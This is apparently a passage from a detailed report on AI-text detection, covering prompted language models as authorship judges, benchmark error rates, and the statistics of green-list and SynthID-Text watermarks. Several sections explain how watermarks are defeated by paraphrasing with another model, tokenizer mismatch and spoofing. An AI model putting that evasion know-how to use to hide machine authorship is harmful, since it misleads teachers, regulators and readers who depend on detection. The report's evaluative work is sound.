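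Desai and colleagues give a model one document and a fixed prompt, with no web access, tools or other texts for comparison. They ask it who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. "Ideas" means what the author decided to say, such as the claims, the events and their order. The model lists the features it finds and, for each one, gives a quotation and states whether the feature points to a human or AI, how strongly, and why. It then weighs this evidence, names the deciding factor and estimates AI's share of the ideas and of the prose, each from 0 to 1.

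One test document was a fable about a lantern and a firefly, which a person had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2, a model by Anthropic, estimated that AI contributed 90% of the ideas and 10% of the prose. Its explanation cited stock plot choices and a stated moral as evidence of AI ideas, and slips such as "mistook greatness with size" as evidence of a human writer.

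*Detecting the Machine* (2026) also uses a version of the method that replaces the written answer with the probabilities the model assigns to "llm" and "human" as its next word. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. This gives a continuous score but no explanation.

### Why researchers dismissed the method, and what changed

Soon after ChatGPT's release, teachers tried asking it who wrote a text, and the results were bad. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs recalls a Texas A&M professor who gave several students zeroes because ChatGPT had claimed their papers as its own. A chatbot has no memory of what it wrote for other people, so it can only go by the text itself, and early models did this poorly. Desai and colleagues cite two studies, one of them *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, for the older view that prompting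 did worse than trained detectors. As late as May 2026, critics mocked the magazine Granta for asking Claude about a prize-winning story.

n8programs tested successive models on 50 human and 50 AI passages, asking for a one-word answer without reasoning. GPT-4 got 52% right, which is no better than guessing. Three models from spring and summer 2025 got between 62% and 71%, and by early 2026 both the GPT and the Claude series had passed 90%. With only 100 passages, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, but the overall rise is far larger than that.

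The most likely cause is that newer models have seen more AI text in training. When the prompt included four labelled AI passages and four human ones, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 85%, so it could tell the two apart once it had examples. Desai and colleagues also think exposure helps, and cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of web pages from August 2026. General ability may matter as well. Across 61 models, they found a correlation of 0.94 between detection accuracy and an index of overall capability. But more capable models are mostly newer, so the correlation can't separate the effect of ability from that of exposure to AI text.

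n8programs still advised against using these models as detectors. GPT-5.5, the best model in a harder test, wrongly flagged 4.59% of 763 human passages. All of those passages had already fooled another model twice, so the rate on ordinary human writing should be lower. Pangram paid for the model access, and its chief executive suggested the research.

### Vals AI's test on private writing

Public test texts may be in a model's training data. *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, summarises a September 2026 evaluation that avoided this problem by using 494 private writing samples. People wrote 247 of them, and the other 247 were AI rewrites made with prompts that told the model to keep the author's voice. Vals AI kept only rewrites that changed more than half of the original word sequence.

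Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, 98.38%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 95.75%. Because the two groups were the same size, these figures correspond to 8 and 21 errors. The summary doesn't separate false positives from missed AI texts, so Opus 5.5's false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.2%. The test therefore shows that a prompted model can recognise heavy AI rewriting, but not whether the model is safe to use on students.

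### 36,427 documents and four kinds of authorship

Desai and colleagues' study is much larger. They pooled 24 public datasets of essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, academic writing and web text, including the human passages and style imitations that Epoch AI had used to test commercial detectors. They tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents, and ten of those models on the full corpus of 36,427.

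The study also includes IdeaLens, a trained classifier for ideas. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces each document to a paraphrased outline that keeps few of the original words, then classifies the outline. In one experiment, as models wrote from increasingly detailed human plans, the share of texts that IdeaLens flagged fell from 95% to 7%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92%. Both results can be correct, since models still wrote the text even when the ideas came from humans.

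The table shows how often each detector was right on the full corpus. Gemini 4 Carbon is a Google model that Desai and colleagues prompted, and Pangram 4.1 was Pangram's current version at the time.

| Ideas / prose | Documents | Carbon, prose | Pangram 4.1, prose | Carbon, ideas | IdeaLens, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| AI / AI | 16,149 | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 85.0% |
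| Human / AI | 8,539 | 81.3% | not scored | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| AI / human | 50 | 100% | 96% | 62% | 68% |

Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of the fully AI texts, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 99%. The study's headline averages weight the four kinds of authorship equally, so each of the 50 stories in the last row counts for half a percentage point of an average. Those 50 stories are the only evidence on human prose with AI ideas.

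On the 860-document sample, average prose accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 made no errors on the prose of the sample's 229 fully human documents, but that is too few documents to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. Desai and colleagues didn't run Fable 5.2 on the full corpus because of the cost.

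### One false positive in 9,687

Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. The 95% intervals extend to 0.06% for Carbon and 0.04% for Pangram, so the difference is within sampling error. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten (0.10%).

To get this set, Desai and colleagues left out 2,002 documents labelled as human, including everything not in English and some web pages of doubtful origin, such as machine-translated spam. This was reasonable, because a detector that flags a machine-translated page may be right. But most of the apparent false positives were in the excluded group. Carbon scored 99.7% on all 11,689 human documents, so it flagged roughly 35, only one of which was in the English set. The same calculation suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 5% of the excluded documents, and Pangram 4.1 less than 1%. The near-zero false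 positive rates therefore apply only to English.

These figures also apply only to the strongest models. With the same prompt, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged the prose of 18.2% of the human documents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15% of the English set, and limiting that rate to 1% reduced the share of AI prose it caught from 83% to 62%. A teacher who pastes an essay into a free chatbot may not know which model is answering, and a different prompt may also change the error rates.

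Prompting a language model can be cheaper than using a commercial detector. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, which charges 5 cents per 100 words. However, GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't match Carbon's false-positive rate at that price. The study lists costs of about $93 per 1,000 documents for Carbon and $195 for Fable 5.2. At these rates, checking a class's 30 essays would cost about $3 with Carbon and $11 with Pangram.

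Bradley Emi, one of the study's authors, works at Pangram, which also gave the researchers credits. The main finding, that general-purpose models match Pangram's product at a lower price, hardly serves the company's interests. However, one of the study's most important checks uses Pangram's verdicts as the standard.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Many of the 24 datasets were public before the newest models finished training, so Desai and colleagues tested the detectors on 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main corpus. This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the test texts.

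A second check used 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model tested. The prompted models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98% of them. Of the 812 articles Pangram labelled human, Carbon flagged about four (0.5%) as AI, and other models flagged up to 5%. Nobody has verified who wrote the articles, so Pangram may have missed AI text in the four Carbon flagged. If people wrote all four, Carbon's false-positive rate on recent news is nearly 50 times its benchmark rate. Pangram and the models could also be wrong about the same articles.

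A model's familiarity with an author may also distort the figures. In another part of the study, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and it did better the more familiar it was with the reviewer. If recognising an author also helps a model classify a text as human, false-positive rates measured on published writers will understate the rate for unknown students. Desai and colleagues didn't test this, which would require new, unpublished writing by people with little or no text online.

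### Human text that a model has polished

When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose, the best prompted models labelled it as AI in only 81% to 83% of cases. ProseLens, a trained prose classifier, did so in 46%.

Some of these misses occur because the study counts prose as AI if a model has edited it at all. The lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this group. Opus 5.5 correctly labelled 82% of the AI-written or AI-edited prose in their study. It did much better in the Vals AI test, possibly because every rewrite there had changed more than half of the word sequence. A detection rate for AI-edited text is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text AI had changed.

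Carbon estimates separately where the ideas came from, and it correctly attributed them to a person in 98% of these documents. A magazine that allows AI editing but wants original arguments could use that estimate, while a teacher assessing students' prose would need the estimate of who wrote the text.

### What the written reasons can and cannot show

Unlike a bare score, a model's reasons can be checked against the text, to see whether the quotations appear there and the features match the model's description. Some reasons also suggest that the verdict may be wrong. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When it used the same argument on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy on the prose was 35%, compared with 80% otherwise. A "human" verdict based on a date should therefore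 be given little weight.

The reason a model gives for its verdict may not be what produced it. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Carbon, this changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The dates appeared in the explanations but seem to have had little effect on the verdicts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to AI.

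Asking a model for its reasons can make its verdicts more accurate. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, it raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at judging whether the ideas were human or AI by more than ten percentage points. Different models tend to cite the same evidence, though they agree less on which piece was decisive. They cite cues that match earlier research, such as hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose and explicitly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas.

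People also hedge and end stories with a moral. From an explanation that cites these features in one essay, a reader can't tell how many honest writers share them or how often the model wrongly flags such writers. Finding that out requires running the same model and prompt on many texts by similar people and counting the false positives. The prompt required quotations and reasons for every verdict, including the wrong verdicts on about ten human-written English documents that Opus 5.5 labelled as AI.

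## Reading the figures for watermark detectors

A watermark detector tests for a pattern that the generator deliberately added, so it doesn't rely on AI text reading differently from human text. Testers can calculate its false-positive rate before trying it on any human text, which they can't do with other detectors. Papers often quote calculated rates of a few in 100,000, but the real rate on ordinary text can be far higher. The companies that watermark their chatbots' text have not published error rates for their detectors.

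### How the green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a scheme that steers a model towards a different random part of its vocabulary at every step. To choose each token, the generating program does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the previous token, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. A private version also mixes in a secret key.
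2. It uses this number to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by e^δ. Suppose *letter* and *window* are green after "She opened the", and δ is 2, so e^δ is 7.39. Their probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10 become weights of 1.85 and 0.74, while *door* and *box* keep 0.50 and 0.15. Dividing by the total of 3.24 gives *letter* 57%, *window* 23%, *door* 15% and *box* 5%. The chance of a green token rises from 35% to 80%.

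After a different word, *door* may be green and *letter* red, so the watermark does not favour any word throughout the text. A stricter version never allows a red token, which makes the pattern very strong but would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". With a moderate δ, the model usually still picks a token that is almost certain, even when it is red.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It splits the text into tokens, uses the previous token to recreate the two lists at each position, and counts the green tokens.

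### From a green count to a false-positive rate

Unmarked text of T tokens should contain γT green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector's score is the distance between the actual count G and that average, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked through a case using 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small Meta language model, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. Unmarked text should average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5, which gives a z of 59.5 / 7.07 = 8.4.

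The detector flagged texts that scored more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, which takes 129 green tokens. If the scores of unwatermarked texts follow a bell curve, about 3 in 100,000 will exceed this threshold, and this is the nominal false-positive rate. The detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts. In most of those it missed, the model had little choice of words, as when it reproduced a memorised passage.

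Testers have to measure the false-positive rate of Binoculars or Pangram because it depends on how people write. A watermark instead splits the vocabulary at random into green and red lists. Anyone who writes without knowing the lists, whether a novelist or a student writing in a second language, has a chance γ of using a green token at each new position. The test's null hypothesis is that the writer did not know the lists, so the false-positive rate can be calculated.

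Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran the detector on about 500 human texts for each of 12 combinations of settings, and their results table shows no false positives. This is weak support for the nominal false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. *TANGO* (2026), a paper on another watermark, gives an upper 95% limit of 0.74% for a detector with no false positives among 500 texts. That limit is more than 200 times the nominal rate.

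### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the count of green tokens follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate far from the average. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a text of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, where chance would give 9. They put the probability of this at 6 in 100 trillion. The exact probability, from the binomial distribution, is nearly 5 in 100 billion, more than 700 times as high. The text would be flagged either way, but very small probabilities from the formula are unreliable.

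Repetition causes a larger error, because the formula assumes that every token's colour is a new coin toss, but a repeated pair of tokens always gets the same colour. Imagine a human-written list of 200 tokens in which the same pair, such as a line break and a bullet, accounts for 40 of them. If the bullet is green after a line break, those 40 tokens are all green, and the total reaches 129 if at least 89 of the other 160 are green too. This happens about 9% of the time. If the bullet is red, a false positive is practically impossible. Averaged over possible keys, the false-positive rate is between 4% and 5%, not 0.003%. But if a detector uses one fixed key, everyone who uses this list format faces the same risk, which is either about 9% or almost none.

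Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested the calculation on a much larger scale. They took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and checked each with ten keys, for a million tests per version of the watermark. The measured false-positive rates were much higher than the nominal ones. One unmarked passage about a genus of insects contained so many repeated tokens that the calculated probability of its score was 10⁻²¹.

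Using more than one previous token to choose the green list brought the measured rates closer to theory, since longer sequences repeat less often. But it also makes the watermark easier to damage, because if the list depends on the previous five tokens, changing one token changes the lists for the next five.

Fernandez and colleagues instead made two changes to the detector. They replaced the bell curve with the exact binomial probability of getting at least g green tokens:

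P(G ≥ g) = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = g to T

They also removed duplicates, counting each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested this too. The exact test alone left the measured rates too high. With both changes, the rates matched the theory, except in a version that uses the same green list throughout, where the rate was still slightly too high.

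The effect of duplicates also depends on the language. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, describe a watermark based on bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. The key gives each byte a score between 0 and 1, and the detector tests whether the average is above one half. They ran it on human-written web pages in Chinese and German, 1,500 of each, with five keys:

| | Nominal rate | Chinese, all bytes counted | German, all bytes counted | Either language, duplicates removed |
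|---|---|---|---|---|
| z above 2 | 2.28% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.9–2.1% |
| z above 4 | 0.003% | 0.48% | 0% | 0% |

On Chinese text, the false positive rate at the stricter threshold was about 150 times the nominal rate. On English texts, the rates at z above 2 were 2.4% to 3.0% even with all bytes counted, so a test on English alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

A tester can avoid these calculations by setting the threshold on a calibration set, but the set has to contain human text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) set a threshold so that its watermark detector flagged about 1% of the generator's own unmarked text. The same threshold flagged 4.7% of human text with one generator and 2.9% with another, because the scores of human texts varied more. A false-positive rate measured on unmarked AI text is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector will flag human writing.

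### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

The watermark that companies actually use on a large scale is SynthID-Text, by Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token in a knockout tournament:

1. A hash of the previous four tokens and a secret key gives a random seed.
2. From this seed, each of m functions assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
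3. The program draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's probabilities, so likely tokens can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value under function 1 wins, and ties are settled at random.
5. The winners meet in new pairs under function 2, and so on until one token is left. That is the next token in the text.

With one round, the program draws two candidates, and the winner has a 1 unless both candidates have a 0. If *letter* and *window* are the words with a 1 after "She opened the", and their combined probability is 35%, the tournament raises the chance of getting one of them from 35% to 1 − 0.65² = 58%. Averaged over many seeds, each word still wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, because every word is equally likely to have a 1. This is not true of the green-list watermark. SynthID-Text can also use more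 than two candidates per match, which strengthens the watermark but changes how often each word wins.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. This would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates (over a billion) for every token, but they describe a faster calculation. The simplest detector averages all the 0s and 1s that the 30 functions assign to the text's tokens. A 200-token text has 6,000 of these values. Their average should be around 0.5 in unmarked text, with a standard deviation of 0.0065 if the values are independent, and higher in watermarked text.

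Dathathri and colleagues set the threshold for their detection figures from data rather than from this calculation. They chose it to give a 1% false-positive rate on human answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Their main detector also learns from examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text, so it is partly a trained classifier. The 1% is therefore a measured rate for English answers of this kind, not a mathematical guarantee.

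The results are plotted as curves for different text lengths. On answers by Gemma 7B, a small Google model, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts than an older watermark that also preserves the model's probabilities. The advantage was larger at low temperatures. A version of the detector that can decline to give a verdict reached a 95% true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate on the texts it judged. To interpret such a rate, readers also need the share of texts left without a verdict. If a detector skips 400 of 1,000 watermarked texts and catches 570 of the other 600, its rate is 95% on the texts it judged but only 57% on all of them.

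The best-known number in the paper, nearly 20 million Gemini responses, comes from a comparison of user ratings, not a test of detection. The rates at which users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down did not differ significantly between responses with and without the watermark.

### Why the same watermark scores 39% and 100%

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their figures are far below Wang and Li's for the same method. Published figures for the green-list watermark differ almost as much. All green-list tests listed with δ = 2 in the table used a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary.

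| Test | Watermark | AI texts | FPR | Texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | green list, δ = 2 | OPT-1.3B continuing web news, 200 tokens | 0.003%, nominal | 99.4% |
| Fernandez and colleagues | green list, δ = 2 | Guanaco-7B, a chat model, following instructions | 0.001%, exact test | 41% |
| Wang and Li | green list, δ = 2 | three small models, up to 200 tokens | 1%, measured | 99.6% |
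| Wang and Li | SynthID-Text | the same three models, up to 200 tokens | 1%, measured | 100% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | two chat models answering questions, 200 tokens | 1%, measured | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | the same two models, 400 tokens | 1%, measured | 56–59% |

The stricter threshold explains little of the gap between 99.4% and 41%. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised their threshold to z = 5, which is stricter than the one Fernandez and colleagues used, they still detected 98.8% of watermarked texts. The differences in generator and task are a more likely cause. A watermark can only affect choices between plausible words, and chat models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words than small models continuing a web page. Some of the chat answers may also have been short, which makes a watermark harder to detect.

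The figures also depend on the detector. Nemecek and colleagues used the simple average of the 0s and 1s, while Dathathri and colleagues found that other ways of scoring could do better. Nemecek and colleagues also set their threshold on unmarked text from the same chat models. The results in *WoE Wrote It?* suggest that the false-positive rate on human text may therefore not have been 1%. On computer code, Nemecek and colleagues' AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.57, close to guessing.

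None of these rates applies directly to Gemini or Claude, because their models, settings and detectors all differ from those in the tests. The 100% and 39% figures both come from sound tests, but finding out which is closer for a particular chatbot requires testing that chatbot's own text.

A watermark detector's true-positive rate can be compared with another detector's only at the same false-positive rate and text length. A classifier that catches 99% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate isn't necessarily better than a watermark detector that catches 98% at 0.003%. The threshold matters most when the watermark is weak. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 1, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 77% of watermarked texts at a threshold of z = 4 but 50% at z = 5.

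The comparison also needs to use the same AI texts for both kinds of detector, because a watermark detector's true-positive rate covers only text from the system that added the watermark. Suppose Claude wrote 40% of the AI essays in a school and a detector for Claude's watermark catches 90% of those. The detector then catches only 36% of the school's AI essays. A classifier tested on essays from every common chatbot might have a lower true-positive rate and still find more of them.

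### Which companies watermark text

Google has used SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website since 2024, but the watermark did not initially cover every way of accessing the models. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash accessed through Google's API, consistent with what Google had said.

Anthropic followed in August 2026, when Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide and covers 19 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and several released before August. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature,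 top-p or top-k setting.

About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content. Signing does not show that a company watermarks its text, because the code accepts other marking methods. The code also exempts texts under 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. One of its concerns was that, at ChatGPT's scale, even a low false-positive rate would mean many wrongly flagged texts.

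Nemecek and colleagues report that no company with a watermark in use has published its detector's calibration or error rates. Neither of Anthropic's two pages gives a true-positive or false-positive rate. Outsiders also have little chance to measure these rates themselves. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Google's service gave a verdict on a text but no score, so a tester could not see how close the text was to the threshold or how moving the threshold would change the error rates. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview, open to approved regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, among others.

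A school with access could still measure the false-positive rate at the provider's threshold by submitting essays that it knows students wrote without AI. It could not check whether the detector removes duplicates or how the provider set the threshold. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes that auditors hold providers to two separate limits, one on how often the detector attributes unmarked text to their system and one on how often it fails to recognise marked text. The method compares each text's score with the scores of known texts. If 4 of 999 unmarked texts score at least as high as a new text, the new text's p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.5%. This controls the false-positive rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or that tokens are independent, but only if the new text comes from the same kind of source as the 999.

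*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) ran SynthID-Text in an open-source toolkit on 184 paraphrased human texts without a watermark. The detector flagged 10 of them, or 5.4% (95% interval 3.0% to 9.7%). This was not Google's own detector, so the result supports no definite conclusion about Gemini. But it shows that such checks are necessary, because the name of a method does not guarantee a low false-positive rate.

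### What a positive result shows

A positive result is evidence that one particular AI system produced or processed the text. It does not show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Anthropic says the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

The clearest case is a student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it. Claude chose every English word, so the translation carries the watermark. If someone asks Claude only to correct the punctuation, the text will probably contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected. Between these extremes, detection depends on how much Claude changed and how long the text is. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), raised the same problem for press officers who write their own releases and use Claude to tidy or translate them.

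In such cases, the detector has made no error. Its false-positive rate counts only flagged texts that have no watermark, so a rate of 3 in 100,000 does not protect an honest writer who used AI for a translation. This matters especially for people who write in a second language, because they may rely more on AI for editing and translation. Their style can raise their scores on other detectors, but it should not raise a watermark score.

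A positive result could also mean that someone else forged the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this attack, called "spoofing", among the known weaknesses of watermarks. An attacker who has worked out part of the pattern can produce text that carries it. Spoofing is unlikely to explain a positive result on a student essay, but it is a more serious possibility where somebody has a reason to discredit the author.

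### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result from Claude's detector doesn't show whether Gemini or ChatGPT wrote the text, because each company has its own key. It also doesn't rule out Claude, because the text may come from a Claude model without a watermark, it may be too short for the detector, or somebody may have rewritten it.

Light editing often leaves enough of the watermark's pattern to detect. If a text has 1,000 tokens written under the strict version of the green-list scheme, which allows no red tokens, changing 200 of them can turn at most 400 red, since each change also affects the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3. Wang and Li found that AUROC stayed above 0.99 for both the green list and SynthID-Text in nearly every test after 15% of the words were deleted at random.

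Rewriting with another model is much more effective. In Wang and Li's tests, it reduced the AUROC of SynthID-Text to between 0.70 and 0.98, depending on the rewriting model. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the detector initially detected a SynthID watermark in 59 texts, but in only one of them after paraphrasing.

Even for unedited text from the right model, a negative result can be weak evidence. At 200 tokens, Nemecek and colleagues' detector gave a negative result for 61% of watermarked texts and 99% of unmarked ones. If a reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had written a text, a negative result should lower that probability to 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.99) = 38%.

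Detectors that work with tokens also have to split the text into the same tokens as the generator did. Wang and Li gave such detectors the right key but a different model's tokenizer. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of texts caught fell from 99.6% to about 1.5% for the green list, and from 100% to 0.6% for SynthID-Text. ByteMark avoids the problem because a text's bytes are the same whichever tokenizer is used, but its benefits depend on companies agreeing to share one method and one key.

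Until then, a tester can try several ways of dividing the text, but this raises the false-positive rate, as it did when Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors. Wang and Li tried six ways, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. For each of the two watermarks, the six tests together flagged 5.8% of the human texts. A teacher who submits every essay to six companies' detectors can expect a similar increase. To keep the combined rate at or below 1%, each detector needs a rate of 0.17%, and the stricter threshold will make it miss more AI text.

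## Checking text length and decoding strategy

A detector's results depend on the length of the tested texts and on the decoding strategy, which is how the generator selected each word, but many papers give few details of either. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares its benchmark with 12 earlier public collections of AI text. None of the 12 varied the decoding strategy, and some did not state which one they used.

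### Evidence adds up over tokens

One word is weak evidence of who wrote a text, so a detector becomes accurate by combining evidence from many words. If the tokens are independent, the difference between the average total scores of AI and human texts grows in proportion to the number of tokens n, while the random variation in those totals grows only with √n. The difference measured in standard deviations therefore grows with √n, so making a text four times as long doubles that difference.

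The green-list watermark is the simplest example because its z-score is already in standard deviations. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 80% of a text's T tokens are green, about the share that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured when they introduced the method. The average z-score is (0.8T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.6√T:

| Tokens | Average z | Watermarked texts with z above 4 |
|---|---|---|
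| 25 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 58% |
| 100 | 6.0 | 99% |

The last column assumes that every token has an 80% chance of being green, whatever the other tokens are.

Other detectors also become more accurate on longer texts in the same way. Suppose a detector's scores for human and AI texts of 50 tokens follow bell curves of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart. Its AUROC is 0.76, and it catches 9% of the AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. With 200 tokens, the AUROC rises to 0.92 and the detector catches 37%. With 800 tokens, the AUROC is 0.998 and it catches 95%.

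### A threshold for long texts can fail on short ones

Length also affects the false-positive rate. Some detectors use an average per token, such as the mean log probability, and an average over 50 tokens has four times the standard deviation of one over 800. Suppose a tester chooses a threshold that flags 1% of 800-token human texts, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. For 50-token texts, the same threshold is only 0.58 standard deviations above the average, so the detector flags 28% of those written by humans.

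Real tokens are not independent, so the actual increase would be different, but scores for short texts would still vary more. Fast-DetectGPT and the watermark z-score divide by a standard deviation that depends on the text's length, which should reduce the problem. Any detector's calibration set needs to include human texts as short as the ones the detector will check.

### A limit on every detector, and how length raises it

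*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit that applies to all detectors. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two sources give to each possible text. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they have no text in common.

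Suppose the model continues "She opened the" with *door* (0.50), *letter* (0.25), *box* (0.15) or *window* (0.10), while a novelist uses each word equally often. The probabilities differ by 0.25, 0, 0.10 and 0.15, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.25. A detector that flags only *door* flags 50% of the model's words and 25% of the novelist's. This difference of 25 percentage points is the largest any rule can achieve.

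In general, TPR ≤ FPR + TV. If a detector reached this limit at every false-positive rate, its ROC curve would start at a height of TV and climb diagonally until it reached 1. The area above the curve would be a triangle of size (1 − TV)²/2, which gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate requires 0.89.

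Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models imitate people more closely, so TV should shrink and detection should become harder. They support this with two small experiments. In one, larger neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token sequences more accurately than smaller ones. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's tokens into five groups and found that larger versions of GPT-2 produced sequences of groups closer to those in web text. This grouping hides most differences between texts, so the true distances could be much larger.

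Mitchell and colleagues objected that DetectGPT still had a high AUROC on text from the largest models then available. Newer results support this objection. In Desai and colleagues' study, Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents and flagged about 0.1% of human ones. TPR cannot exceed FPR + TV, so the TV between those two groups of texts must have been at least about 0.97.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that TV depends on how much text the detector has. For a single sample with a TV of 0.1, the limit on AUROC is about 0.6. With more independent samples from the same source, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast. The four-word example shows the effect, if every position has the same probabilities:

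| Words | TV | Limit on AUROC | AUROC of the best possible detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 10 | about 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 20 | about 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The best possible detector compares the probabilities that the two sources give to the whole text. Chakraborty and colleagues write that this detector always reaches the limit on AUROC, but the table shows that it can fall short. Reaching the limit requires TPR = FPR + TV at every threshold, and the detector is only guaranteed to achieve this at one.

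They also estimate how the required number of samples n grows:

n ∝ (1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

Here TV is the distance for a single sample. Halving TV quadruples the amount of text a detector needs, and raising the target AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles that amount. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so a teacher cannot use it to calculate how many words are enough.

A sample can be a sentence or a whole post. Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a social media account with many posts, which a detector can judge together if one source wrote them all. Sentences in an essay are less useful than independent samples because they share a topic and partly repeat the same evidence. A second version of the formula accounts for this dependence, which increases the amount of text required.

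Some of their experimental evidence is weaker than it looks. Their estimate of the best possible AUROC for GPT-2 text rose from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. But they had only 500 passages of each kind, and most six-word sequences would occur just once in so little text. Even two samples from the same writer would therefore look very different by this measure, so 0.97 is probably too high. Their tests of real detectors are better evidence. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and the commercial ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts became longer.

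### What length does in practice

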